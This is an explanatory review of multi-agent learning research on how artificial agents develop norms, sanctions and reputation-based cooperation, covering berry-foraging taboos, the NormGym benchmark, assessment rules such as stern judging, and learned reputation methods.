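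Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, because it magnifies weak patterns that arise by chance in early play. This happens whether or not the pattern is good. In several runs, the group settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents ate everything that grew, a blue field would yield about 1.8 times as many points as an even mixture in which all agents found their favourite berries, but only two-thirds as many as a red or green field.

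The majority's sanctions then penalize agents that leave the blue norm. An agent that replants a site in red turns red itself, and the others are more likely to zap it. It also gains little from replanting, because with 20 red berries and 364 blue ones, a red site regrows about 18 times more slowly than a blue one. To an agent that prefers red, a red site becomes as valuable as a blue one only when a third of the field is red. Reaching that share takes many agents planting red together while the others zap them.

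A field planted entirely in blue is at least better than a mixed one. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in other games the same design might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They also note that enforcement has drawbacks and may not always be worthwhile.

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses the correlated equilibrium, a concept from game theory, to explain how norms emerge. In this kind of equilibrium, players coordinate through signals, and no player gains by ignoring its own signal. A game can have many of these equilibria, some much worse than others, which fits the blue fields.

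### Practising on a pointless rule

A blue norm at least settles which colour to plant, but some rules have no direct benefit. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) call these "silly rules". In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, they asked whether such a rule could still help a group.

The agents collected berries of 24 colours, each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, the value of every later berry fell to 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries and could hardly tell which colour had poisoned it.

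Eating the poisonous berry was taboo in two of the three conditions, and nothing was taboo in the third. An agent that broke the taboo appeared to the others in a different colour, which marked it for punishment. Any agent that was zapped lost 35 points. The punisher gained a net 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it was not. Köster and colleagues supplied both the rule and the reward for enforcing it, so their agents, unlike those of Vinitsky and colleagues, did not have to work out what the group disapproved of.

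Agents learned to avoid the poison only when they had the taboo. After the initial learning, agents with the taboo also had a higher collective return than those without it, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. Each justified zap lowers the group's total by 20 points. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry it eats, so a zap produces a net gain if it keeps one agent healthy for seven more berries.

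Under the pointless rule, eating a second, harmless berry was also taboo. Punishing harmless behaviour wastes points, but groups with both taboos learned to avoid the poison faster and more thoroughly than groups with one. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and the groups with both taboos had a significantly higher collective return in three of them, all around the middle. Two of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

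Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice. Chasing and zapping a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives agents more opportunities to learn it. Agents have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately, but this is easier when punishment is quick and reliable.

They checked this by placing trained agents alone in a room with a single object. Agents from groups with both taboos punished a marked player more readily and avoided the poisonous berry more. Across the 15 groups with only the useful taboo, the groups that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). In the groups with both taboos, the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and not statistically significant.

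In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), some groups with one taboo went back to zapping unmarked agents, but no group with both taboos did. The second taboo also tended to help more when there were more players, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, although the benefit did not grow steadily with any of these.

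The advantage in total points was temporary, so a pointless rule seems most useful while a group is still learning to enforce rules. The experiment also does not explain why agents would start punishing, because the designers rewarded them for it. Köster and colleagues' agents learned to punish whatever earned them a reward, in line with the title of a 1992 paper they cite, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

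*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) gives a different reason why pointless rules might help. In its formal model, groups with more pointless rules get higher payoffs, as long as the rules themselves don't reduce payoffs. The extra rules give members more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules, and so to judge whether it is worth staying.

### Language models as newcomers

*Normative Modules* (2024) tests whether language models can learn a group's rules from its sanctions without months of simulated practice. Agents chose which crop to harvest while chieftains announced what the group should grow. Agents could criticise one another for following or ignoring a chieftain. An agent with an added component for learning norms generally followed the chieftain with real authority more often than an agent without that component.

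*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more demanding test. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where 5 to 9 other agents follow a hidden rule. The 50 rules are arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training. One might require a queue to zigzag, and another might reserve certain seats for agents with a particular shirt colour. When any agent breaks the rule, a red X appears on it for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule while pursuing its own goals. It then performs new tasks without updating its belief about the rule, and succeeds at a task only if it completes it without any violations.

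| Newcomer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule in advance | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Four smaller open models | 0 to 3.3% |
| Q-learners with neural networks, trained separately on each rule | 8.0% or 12.7%, depending on the network |

The best human performance on each of 25 rules averaged 88 per cent, which shows that the task is feasible but not how well a typical person does.

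GPT-5.6 Sol's two results suggest that following the rule is much easier than discovering it. The Q-learners had a different problem. One version completed all its tasks when Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, but only 10.7 per cent with the penalties in place. The penalties may have discouraged it from acting at all, without teaching it which actions were wrong.

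The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they watched others behave correctly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the belief only after it was penalized itself. Human participants mostly reported learning by watching others, or from both watching and their own experience. Making sanctions public therefore helps only if learners use the information, as the classifier agents did when they gained from sanctions they had not witnessed.

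Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some rules and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose from 0 to at most 13.7 per cent, and it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

The newcomers in these tests could not punish anyone, so the results are about compliance, not enforcement. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents can report one another for violating norms, and a report may lead to a ban. The prompt describes reporting as every agent's responsibility, so the motive to enforce comes from an instruction, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues used an engineered reward.

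## Q-learners that judge one another by reputation

In the sanction games, an agent that disapproved of another had to chase and zap it. Indirect reciprocity uses a milder penalty, in which agents withhold help from those with a bad reputation. Evolutionary models predict that this can keep a population cooperating if observers assign reputations sensibly. Q-learners in the same position often defect unless their designers help them cooperate.

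### What a good reputation is worth

In the simplest version, random pairs of agents play the donation game, but only one agent, the donor, decides whether to help the other, the recipient. An observer then labels the donor good or bad. When the donor later needs help, its new partner can check the label before deciding. Researchers call an agent that helps good recipients and refuses bad ones a discriminator.

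Suppose all agents are discriminators, and a donor knows its recipient's label with probability q and otherwise assumes that the recipient is good. A donor that refuses a good recipient saves c but gets a bad label, which lasts until its next turn as donor. If agents are equally likely to give and to receive, it will be a recipient once, on average, before then. It therefore loses b with probability q, and helping pays if qb > c, or

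q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, agents must know one another's labels more than a third of the time. This resembles the condition for assortment, r > c/b, but here cooperators only have to recognise one another.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the version for Q-learners, γq > c/b. The discount factor γ appears because a learner bears the cost now and gets the benefit a round later. With γ = 0.99, the threshold for q rises only from 0.333 to 0.337.

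### Four ways to assign the label

The four best-known assessment rules depend only on the donor's action and the recipient's label.

| Assessment rule | Helped a good recipient | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
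| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Image scoring is the simplest rule because observers need to know only what the donor did. But it gives discriminators a bad label for refusing bad recipients. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1, a discriminator that refuses a defector saves 1, then loses 3 when another agent refuses it in turn. It would do better to help everyone, but if everyone does that, defectors lose nothing by defecting. The Tit-for-Tat players in the partner-selection experiment had the same problem, because punishing a cheat spoiled their own records.

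Mistakes make this worse. If a donor fails to help by accident, it gets a bad label, the next discriminator refuses it and gets a bad label too, and so on. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports theorists' finding that image scoring cannot stabilise cooperation once such errors occur. Shunning spreads bad labels even faster, because a donor that meets a bad recipient gets a bad label whatever it does.

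Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that survive errors and found eight, now known as the "leading eight". Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what these rules have in common. Good donors help good recipients and stay good. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good, and a bad donor can become good by helping a good recipient.

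The eight rules differ only in how they judge a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses to help one. Each of the three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives eight combinations. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of these rules that ignore the donor's own previous label. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight because they label a good donor bad for refusing to help a bad recipient.

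Glynatsi and colleagues also work out how much error simple standing and stern judging can tolerate. Suppose that observers assign the wrong label 10 per cent of the time and mistake 10 per cent of refusals for help, and that donors who mean to help fail 10 per cent of the time. Both rules then keep cooperation stable if b exceeds 1/(0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 1.54 times c. The standard game, with b = 3c, meets this condition.

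### Learning to act under a good rule

A cooperative population is stable if a few agents who behave differently cannot do better than the rest. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García, Hailes and Musolesi tested whether Q-learners would become cooperative by themselves.

Ten agents met in random pairs, 200 times per episode, and both agents in a pair decided simultaneously whether to donate. Each agent carried a public label of 0 or 1, which had no built-in meaning. An action rule specifies whether to donate for each of the four combinations of the agent's own label and its partner's, so there are 16 possible rules. At first the agents learned only how to act, while a central observer assigned labels by stern judging, with 1 as the good label. The observer made one mistake in every 1,000 judgements.

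With b = 10c, the agents reached about 40 per cent cooperation over 10,000 episodes. With b = 5c, they did hardly any better than under a rule that labelled everyone bad, whereas evolutionary models predict 70 to 75 per cent cooperation for stern judging with about ten agents. The learners typically settled on defecting regardless of the labels.

The incentive to cooperate was strong enough. The agents explored at a rate of 0.1, so a discriminator helped a good partner 95 per cent of the time and a bad one 5 per cent of the time. With b = 5, keeping a good label among discriminators therefore added 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to an agent's expected payoff in the next game, or about 4.4 after discounting and labelling errors, while cooperating cost only c = 1.

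### Why the cooperative equilibrium is hard to reach

A good label has this value only if other agents act on labels. If a share x of an agent's partners are discriminators and the rest always defect, the label is worth x times as much. Cooperating then brings more reward than defecting only if x exceeds roughly c/b, which is one fifth when b = 5c.

Learners that start with random estimates are far from this share. Some help partners labelled 1, others help partners labelled 0, and on average neither label brings more help. Defecting then earns c more in every situation, and the agents learn to defect before the labels acquire a meaning. This outcome is also stable under Glynatsi and colleagues' formula, because nobody gains by earning a good reputation if everyone always defects. The agents therefore face something like a stag hunt, a game in which both cooperation and defection are stable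 and players can get stuck in the worse one.

Stern judging also makes it harder for a population to leave defection. A defector is labelled bad after refusing to help a good partner and good after refusing to help a bad one. In a population of defectors, about half therefore have a good label at any time, so an agent that starts helping good partners mostly helps defectors.

Evolutionary models avoid some of these difficulties because an agent can copy a successful agent's whole action rule. A Q-learner has to build the rule one situation at a time from its own rewards. It must also connect helping one agent with later receiving help from another, which it can do if it observes its own label. Its estimates for situations in which its label is good then rise, and the learning rule passes part of this increase back to the estimate for the action that earned the label.

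Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that this indirect chain is the main difficulty for learners. They placed one learner in a population that already followed simple standing or stern judging, and several standard learning algorithms still ended up doing the same thing in every situation. A method that calculated how the learner's actions would change its reputation, and so others' behaviour, achieved 99 per cent of the reward from full cooperation. The algorithms that failed used neural networks and could choose how much to donate, so the result may not apply to Q-learners with two actions.

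A comparison with *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) also suggests that the delay matters. Its 50 Q-learners, who also carried group labels, learned under fixed assessment rules. Each agent credited any help it received directly to its own last move as a donor, so it did not have to trace the value through its reputation. With b = 10c, stern judging produced nearly as much cooperation as stability analysis predicts, whereas some other rules fell well short. When b was lower, the outcome depended heavily on whether some agents started with estimates that favoured discriminating.

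Smit and Santos conclude that learners need a strict rule, and results from Glynatsi and colleagues offer a possible reason. Simple standing and stern judging tolerate the same amount of error, but agents that deviate lose more on average under stern judging, which would give a learner a clearer signal.

### Learners that escaped defection

Geng and colleagues' Q-learners did move from defection to cooperation. In one simulation, 100 agents played under image scoring with b = 5c and knew a partner's label 90 per cent of the time. Although their initial estimates all favoured defecting, they learned to help good partners. However, the designers made them always defect against bad partners, which removed the main flaw of image scoring and meant that every agent acted on labels from the start. By the argument above, this makes cooperation much easier to reach.

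In their other simulations, which are harder to explain away, populations that started from constant defection could reach the cooperative strategy under each of the leading eight norms. Q-learners can sustain that strategy if γ exceeds c/b and agents always know one another's labels.

Geng and colleagues attribute such escapes to chance. Their agents updated their estimates from batches of 64 experiences, and small batches vary enough to occasionally push a population out of defection. In a stag hunt, the rate of these escapes fell exponentially as batches grew. Their agents also began by acting at random and reduced their exploration rate to 0.01, while the 2021 agents kept it at 0.1. No experiment has varied these settings one at a time, so it is unclear which matters. The 2021 result therefore shows that ordinary Q-learning can fail under a good assessment rule, but not that it always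 will.

### Fixed agents and imagined games

Anastassacos, García and their colleagues tried two remedies with b = 5c. The first, seeding, included agents that always followed the discriminating rule and did not learn. Two of these among ten agents were enough for the other eight to cooperate reliably over 50,000 episodes, and the same proportion worked in populations of other sizes.

The threshold agrees with the c/b condition. If one of a learner's nine possible partners is a fixed discriminator, a good label is worth about 5/9 = 0.55 in the next game, less than the cost of 1. With two fixed discriminators, it is worth about 1.10, so a learner gains by cooperating with good partners even if every other learner defects. If this explanation is right, one fixed agent in ten should be about enough at b = 10c, but the study did not test this.

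The learners became discriminators themselves instead of cooperating with everyone. Under stern judging, an agent that helps a bad partner loses its good label, so unconditional cooperation isn't worthwhile. In the partner-selection experiment, by contrast, unconditional cooperators earned the most.

The second remedy was an engineered reward based on what the researchers call introspection. After each game, the agent's reward combined its real payoff with the payoff it would have earned against a copy of itself. Suppose the imagined game has weight w, and the agent treats its partner as it would treat its copy. Cooperating instead of defecting then changes its reward by

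−(1 − w)c + w(b − c) = wb − c

which is positive if w exceeds c/b. This is the assortment condition again, with w in place of r. The agent learns as if it met its own kind with probability w, although its real partners are still random.

Introspection raised cooperation to at most 75 per cent. It gave agents a reason to cooperate but did not make them agree on which label deserved help. Some learned to help only partners labelled 1, and others only those labelled 0. Under stern judging, the first type always ends up with label 1 and the second with label 0, apart from errors. Each type therefore helps its own members and refuses the others. In an evenly split population of ten, an agent would help only four of its nine possible partners.

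Fixed discriminators establish what the labels mean, so they complement introspection. With introspection, one fixed agent in 20 was enough for at least 90 per cent cooperation.

The exact amount of introspection is less certain. In the paper's formula, α is the weight on the real payoff, but in its discussion a higher α means more introspection. The paper also gives the best value of α as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another.

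### When the agents also do the judging

In the hardest version, the agents labelled one another instead of relying on a central observer. After each game, a randomly chosen third agent judged both players. For each player, the judge saw what the player had done and the label of the player's partner, then chose 0 or 1. A judge therefore also had four possible situations and 16 possible assessment rules. The labels were still public, unlike in settings where each observer keeps its own opinion.

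Judges received no reward for judging, and a label mostly affects how other agents treat its recipient. A judge's later rewards were therefore almost the same whichever label it assigned, which gave it little to learn from. Without help, the agents soon learned to defect unconditionally. The labels then meant nothing, which made a useful assessment rule even harder to learn.

| Who assigned labels (b = 5c) | Fixed discriminators | Introspection | Cooperation |
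|---|---|---|---|
| Central observer, stern judging | None | No | Hardly more than with meaningless labels |
| Central observer, stern judging | 20% | No | Reliable |
| Central observer, stern judging | None | Yes | Up to 75% |
| Central observer, stern judging | 5% | Yes | At least 90% |
| The agents | None | No | Agents converged on defection |
| The agents | 50% | No | 30% among the learners |
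| The agents | 50% | Yes | 80% |

When agents did the judging, introspection alone worked better than seeding alone, but the agents did not coordinate on a rule and cooperation did not emerge consistently. Even with both remedies, half the population had to be fixed agents.

With both remedies, the agents settled on image scoring about 75 per cent of the time and also learned to discriminate. Image scoring may have been easier to learn because its labels stay informative when most agents defect. Only agents who have just cooperated are then labelled good, whereas under stern judging half the defectors are too.

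*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* describes this combination as a stable equilibrium, which is doubtful given the flaw of image scoring. A learner that also helped bad partners would keep its good label and gain more than it lost by helping. The agents may have kept discriminating because the population was mostly cooperative, so they rarely met a bad partner and had little chance to learn this. The fixed agents, half the population, also kept refusing bad partners whatever the learners did. Removing the fixed agents after training would show whether the learners' cooperation could last without them.

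### Reputation that changes whose payoffs count

In *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 Q-learners sit on a grid, and each round every agent plays the same move against all four of its neighbours. An agent's reputation, between 0 and 1, rises by a fixed step when it cooperates and falls by the same step when it defects. Each agent observes only how many agents cooperated in the group made up of itself and its neighbours.

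Reputation enters through the reward from which the agent learns:

reward = (1 − R) × own payoff + R × neighbours' average payoff

where R is the average reputation of its neighbours. Among neighbours with bad reputations, the agent learns from its own payoff, as an ordinary Q-learner would. Among reputable neighbours, it learns mainly from how well they are doing.

Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector earns 1 + t against a cooperator, who gets −t. This is a donation game with c = t and b = 1 + t. Cooperating lowers an agent's own average payoff by t and raises its neighbours' average by (1 + t)/4. Ignoring later effects, cooperating therefore increases the agent's reward if R exceeds 4t/(1 + 5t).

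R must exceed 0.48 at t = 0.3 and 0.56 at t = 0.47. Cooperators' reputations tend towards 1 and defectors' towards 0, so an agent needs at least two cooperating neighbours out of four at t = 0.3 and three at t = 0.47. Isolated cooperators therefore tend to stop cooperating, whereas those inside a cluster continue.

In the simulations, the whole population cooperated when t was 0.42 or less. Near t = 0.47, the outcome depended on chance. In some runs cooperation nearly vanished before a few surviving clusters grew until about 80 per cent of agents cooperated, while in others the clusters died out. At higher values of t, everyone defected. The standard game, b = 3c, corresponds to t = 0.5, slightly above the values for which Zhao and colleagues report mixed outcomes. Cooperation also required agents to learn slowly and weight future rewards heavily.

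*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) rewards reputation directly. Its agents also play on a grid, but each one's reward is a weighted sum of its payoff and its own reputation score, so an agent gains from a good reputation even if no other agent reacts to it. In Zhao and colleagues' model, an agent's reputation only changes how much its neighbours care about the agents around them, and never enters its own reward.

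Zhao and colleagues conclude that reputation can support cooperation without directly rewarding it. The payoffs of the game stay the same, but the agents don't learn from those payoffs alone, and when R is 1, an agent ignores its own payoff. The learning rule is therefore an engineered reward in the sense used here, much like introspection, which also counts a payoff the agent does not receive. Indirect reciprocity also depends on agents refusing to cooperate with a neighbour who has a bad reputation, but in this model an agent makes the same move against all its neighbours and cannot single one out. A selfish agent placed among these learners could exploit them, and its owner would have no reason to give it the same learning rule.

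## Deep networks that form reputations of their own

The Q-learners that labelled one another needed outside help to make their labels meaningful, and each agent's label was only a 0 or a 1. Deep networks can remember a series of encounters or give graded scores, and researchers have tried several ways of getting them to learn for themselves whom to trust.

### Random stakes in other agents' payoffs

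A learner trained against Tit-for-Tat learns to cooperate, but two learners trained together usually both defect, so neither meets a partner that rewards cooperation. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, made partners' behaviour more varied by giving agents random stakes in one another's payoffs, a method known as RUSP.

At the start of each training episode, the program splits the agents into random groups. Each agent's reward is a weighted average of the payoffs in its group, with newly drawn weights, so an agent alone in a group is rewarded only for its own payoff. Each agent sees only its own reading of the weights, with random noise added, and is told how noisy that reading is.

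Baker used a repeated donation game in which cooperating gives the partner b = 4 and takes c = 2 from the cooperator. If an agent's reward gives weight s to its partner, cooperating changes that reward by 4s − 2(1 − s), which is positive when s exceeds one third. With two agents, the program groups them in half of the episodes, and it draws the weights so that s exceeds one third in three quarters of those. An agent therefore has an immediate reason to cooperate in about three out of eight episodes.

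The noise makes the partner's behaviour informative. An agent with a poor reading doesn't know whether it shares the partner's payoff, but the partner may have a better reading. If the partner cooperates, the two are more likely to be in the same group, so it makes sense to cooperate in return. Baker's results from varying the training fit this explanation.

| Training | What two agents learned |
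|---|---|
| Own payoffs only | Always defect |
| Random stakes, separate readings and separate noise levels | Cooperate with each other, defect more against a constant defector |
| Both agents get the same reading | Always defect |
| Separate readings but the same noise level | Cooperate, often even with a constant defector |
| Group members share payoffs equally, no noise | No reciprocity |

If both agents get the same reading, neither learns anything new from the other's moves. Baker also found it crucial to replace each agent with an earlier version of itself 10 per cent of the time, which exposed the learners to more varied behaviour.

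For the tests, Baker removed the stakes and the noise, so the agents played the ordinary game for ten rounds. They still cooperated with each other and punished defectors, so they needed the engineered reward to learn reciprocity but not to use it afterwards. However, Baker does not report training them further on their own payoffs alone, which might have eroded their cooperation.

### A reputation kept in memory

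Baker then tested whether agents would judge a stranger by how it had treated others. In each round, two of three agents played while the third watched. Each agent was identified by a random string of numbers and had no label or score, so any reputation had to form in the memory of the agents' recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

In one test, the trained agent sat out while another agent played against a partner that always cooperated or always defected. The trained agent then met that partner for the first time in the last round, and defected far more often against the defector than against the cooperator. Agents trained on their own payoffs, or with random stakes but no noise, never learned to do this.

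In a harder test, the trained agent first played a few rounds with another trained agent, then watched that agent play a constant defector, and finally played both. If its former partner had punished the defector, both would have defected on their last move, so last moves alone would not distinguish them. The trained agent cooperated more with its former partner, by up to 60 percentage points in some runs, but not consistently. It learned this only when training included noise and a large share of earlier versions of the agent.

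Baker's agents also learned to form teams. In a five-player game, two agents that chose each other earned 2 points each, while an agent whose choice was not returned lost 2 and the agent it had chosen gained 1. Agents trained only on their own payoffs formed no teams, but agents trained with random stakes in one another's payoffs formed pairs that mostly lasted the whole episode. In a simulated world with enough food for two of three agents, the same agent accounted for up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, because the other two kept it away from the food. The same training can therefore teach agents to exclude an agent that has done nothing wrong.

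### Scores that change a neighbour's reward

Baker's agents never share their opinions with one another. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) had each agent score its neighbours, and made the scores affect what the neighbours learned from. Their method, LR2, places 400 agents on a grid, where each makes the same move against its four neighbours.

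Every agent has two networks. One sees its own reputation and its neighbours' and chooses whether to cooperate. The other sees the neighbours' moves and reputations and gives each neighbour a score between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation is a running average:

new reputation = α × old reputation + (1 − α) × average score from neighbours

With α = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 0.8 drops to 0.4 if all its neighbours score it 0, and to 0.2 if they do so again. The network that chooses moves learns from a rescaled payoff:

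reward = payoff × [β + (1 − β) × reputation]

The reward is engineered so that, with β = 0.6, which matches the main results, an agent with a perfect reputation learns from its full payoff, while one with a reputation of 0 learns from only 60 per cent of its payoff.

Each scoring network learns from the effects of its scores. After the neighbours have adjusted their play to the rescaled rewards, the agents play again, and each scoring network shifts towards scores that increased its owner's rewards in the later games. The calculation uses the neighbours' own networks, which independently owned agents might not reveal. Training also penalises a scoring network for disagreeing with others that score the same agent.

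The printed formula for the scorer's reward takes the payoff from each neighbour minus the average payoff per neighbour, and adds up these differences. This sum is always zero, so the program presumably applies each difference separately to the neighbour concerned.

### What the learned scores added

Ren and colleagues set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. A defector earns T against a cooperator, who gets S. With T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, agents without reputations never cooperated, while LR2 agents always did. Agents that could see reputations but learned from their unscaled payoffs cooperated 95 per cent of the time, so seeing reputations accounted for most of the gain. With T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, LR2 agents still cooperated 98 per cent of the time, but those that learned from unscaled payoffs never did.

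Ren and colleagues also tried replacing the learned scores with fixed assessment rules and adding agents that ignored reputation. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated as T increased, with S at −0.33.

| | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores (LR2) | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
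| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LR2, 10% of agents ignore reputation | 35% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| LR2, 30% of agents ignore reputation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Simple standing did better than LR2 at the two highest values of T, although Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed rules. Image scoring did almost as well as LR2 throughout, probably because the networks had learned something close to image scoring. They gave defectors reputations below 0.1 and cooperators much higher ones, about 0.75 on average at T = 1.37. The similar figures suggest that the fixed rules ran with the same rescaled rewards. If so, the rescaling matters more than whether networks or fixed rules assign the reputations.

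The rescaled rewards may also explain why cooperation falls so steeply. Suppose a cooperator has a reputation of 0.75, so it learns from 90 per cent of its payoff, and a defector has a reputation of 0, so it learns from 60 per cent. If each has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, the cooperator's reward is 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.40. The defector's is 0.6 × 3.90 = 2.34 at T = 1.30, but 2.47 at T = 1.37. At the higher value, a single defecting neighbour is enough to make defection more attractive. On the same scale, the standard game has T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, which makes cooperation harder than any setting in the table does.

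Rescaling can also work against cooperators. A cooperator surrounded by defectors has a negative payoff, and a good reputation makes it learn from a larger loss.

Cooperation disappeared when each agent had eight neighbours, but stayed at 98 per cent or more when agents met four random partners per round. Ren and colleagues attribute part of LR2's success to clusters of cooperators on the grid, although cooperation was higher without a grid.

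The agents that ignored reputation are the closest test of unfamiliar agents, and a 10 per cent share of them more than halved cooperation at T = 1.30. As in the grid model of Zhao and colleagues, an agent's owner would gain by switching off the rescaling. Ren and colleagues did not test whether trained agents keep cooperating after it is switched off for all of them.

Lin and colleagues point out that the published LR2 code by default adds four times the agent's reputation to its reward instead of rescaling the payoff. This default would reward agents directly for having a good reputation. The results that Ren and colleagues report probably come from the rescaled version, because they cover several values of β, which the additive version doesn't use.

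### Following an action through other agents' opinions

Lin and colleagues do not change the reward. Ordinary learners have to discover from noisy experience that donating brings help later, but their learners calculate this connection using what they call the reciprocity gradient. A gradient measures how much a result changes when something else changes slightly.

In their game, a donor gives any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then gives the donor a score between 0 and 1. Suppose agent A is deciding how much to give B and will later need help from C. The slopes below are made up for illustration, with b = 10 and c = 1.

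1. B's score for A rises by 0.8 for each extra unit A donates.
2. A's reputation rises by 0.5 for each unit by which the new score rises.
3. C's donation to A rises by 0.9 for each unit of A's reputation.
4. Each unit C donates is worth 10 to A.

Multiplying the slopes gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6. For each extra unit it donates, A gives up 1 now and gets 3.6 later, so it learns to give more. If B has a bad reputation and judges by stern judging, the first slope is negative. Donating then damages A's reputation and lowers its immediate payoff, so A learns to give B less. A can therefore learn to treat good and bad recipients differently without being given labels for them.

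An action can also affect A through longer chains, for example if C's response to A changes how others treat C. The program adds up all the chains in one calculation, using the technique that trains neural networks. Lin and colleagues checked this on three untrained agents by changing one network weight slightly and replaying the episode. The reward changed by 0.01013 per unit of weight, and the program had calculated 0.01003.

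The same calculation applies to the scores A gives others. If A gives a good score to a partner that becomes more generous when its own reputation is good, A receives larger donations in return.

A cannot see the rules that B and C follow, so it trains private networks to imitate them from their public donations and scores. It then replays the recorded meetings with these imitations in place of the real agents, calculates the gradient and adjusts its own networks.

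### One learner among agents with fixed rules

In the main test, the learner had to choose both donations and scores. One of its two partners always defected, and the other gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were good. The learner would earn 2.25 per interaction if it cooperated fully with the generous partner and not at all with the defector. It earned 2.225, or 99 per cent of that, and learned to discriminate in both donations and scores in all 20 runs. Three standard algorithms reached 69 to 80 per cent, and none learned to discriminate in both.

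The task is harder than the payoff gap makes it look. An agent that gave everything to both partners, without discriminating between them, could earn up to (10 − 2)/4 = 2.00, or 89 per cent.

Against two stern judges, the learner had to begin with 100 episodes of random donations to gather enough data for its imitations. The imitations then stayed fixed, so a partner that later adopted a different rule would have misled the learner. It learned to discriminate in 7 of 10 runs.

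Much of the success depended on meeting the same partners again. When each agent met every other only once in each role per episode, the payoff in the main test fell to 80 per cent. The learner still usually donated selectively, but in all seven runs it gave everyone the same score. The gradient for its scores was about a fifth as strong as before. Judges in the earlier Q-learning experiments had the same problem.

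The learner cooperates only when doing so raises its own payoff. In another test, one of the fixed partners became generous when its own reputation was good, regardless of the learner's. Alongside this partner and a constant defector, the learner earned 2.34, more than the 2.00 an agent that always gives in full would earn. Lin and colleagues describe its policy as constant cooperation, but a constant donation could yield 2.34 only if it were less than a third of the full amount. In a prisoner's dilemma with stern judges, the learner also exploited partners in good standing.

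Lin and colleagues need no engineered reward, but their fixed partners already follow assessment rules and respond to reputation. If the partners always defected, C's donation would not depend on A's reputation, so the slope in step 3 would be zero and A would learn to defect too. The reciprocity gradient can help a newcomer fit into a society that already uses reputations, but it gives learners no reason to create such a society.

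## When observers disagree about who is good

Most reputation experiments with learning agents give each agent one label that everyone can see. People, and programs with different owners, are more likely to keep their own opinions. Researchers call this private assessment. Two observers who follow the same assessment rule can then disagree about an agent because one of them misperceived or missed what it did. The disagreement can also spread, since each observer uses its own opinion of an agent to judge how others treat that agent.

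The main results on this problem come from simulations and mathematical analyses of evolutionary models, whose agents do not learn from their own rewards.

### How one misperception spreads

Suppose that agents A, B, C and D all follow stern judging, which labels a donor good only for helping a good recipient or refusing a bad one. They watch every game, and all 12 of their opinions of one another start out good. In the first game, A mistakes B's help for a refusal, and nobody makes another mistake after that.

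| Game | What happens | Who changes an opinion | Good opinions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B helps C, but A sees a refusal | A now thinks B is bad | 11 |
| 2 | C helps B | A now thinks C is bad, for helping a bad agent | 10 |
| 3 | A refuses B | B, C and D now think A is bad, for refusing a good agent | 7 |
| 4 | D refuses A | A now thinks D is bad, for refusing a good agent | 6 |

After the fourth game, the split is permanent. B, C and D help one another and refuse A. A counts this as helping bad agents and refusing a good one, so it still thinks they are bad. A refuses all three, so they still think A is bad. Every agent has followed the rule since the first game, yet half of all pairings of donor and recipient now end in refusal.

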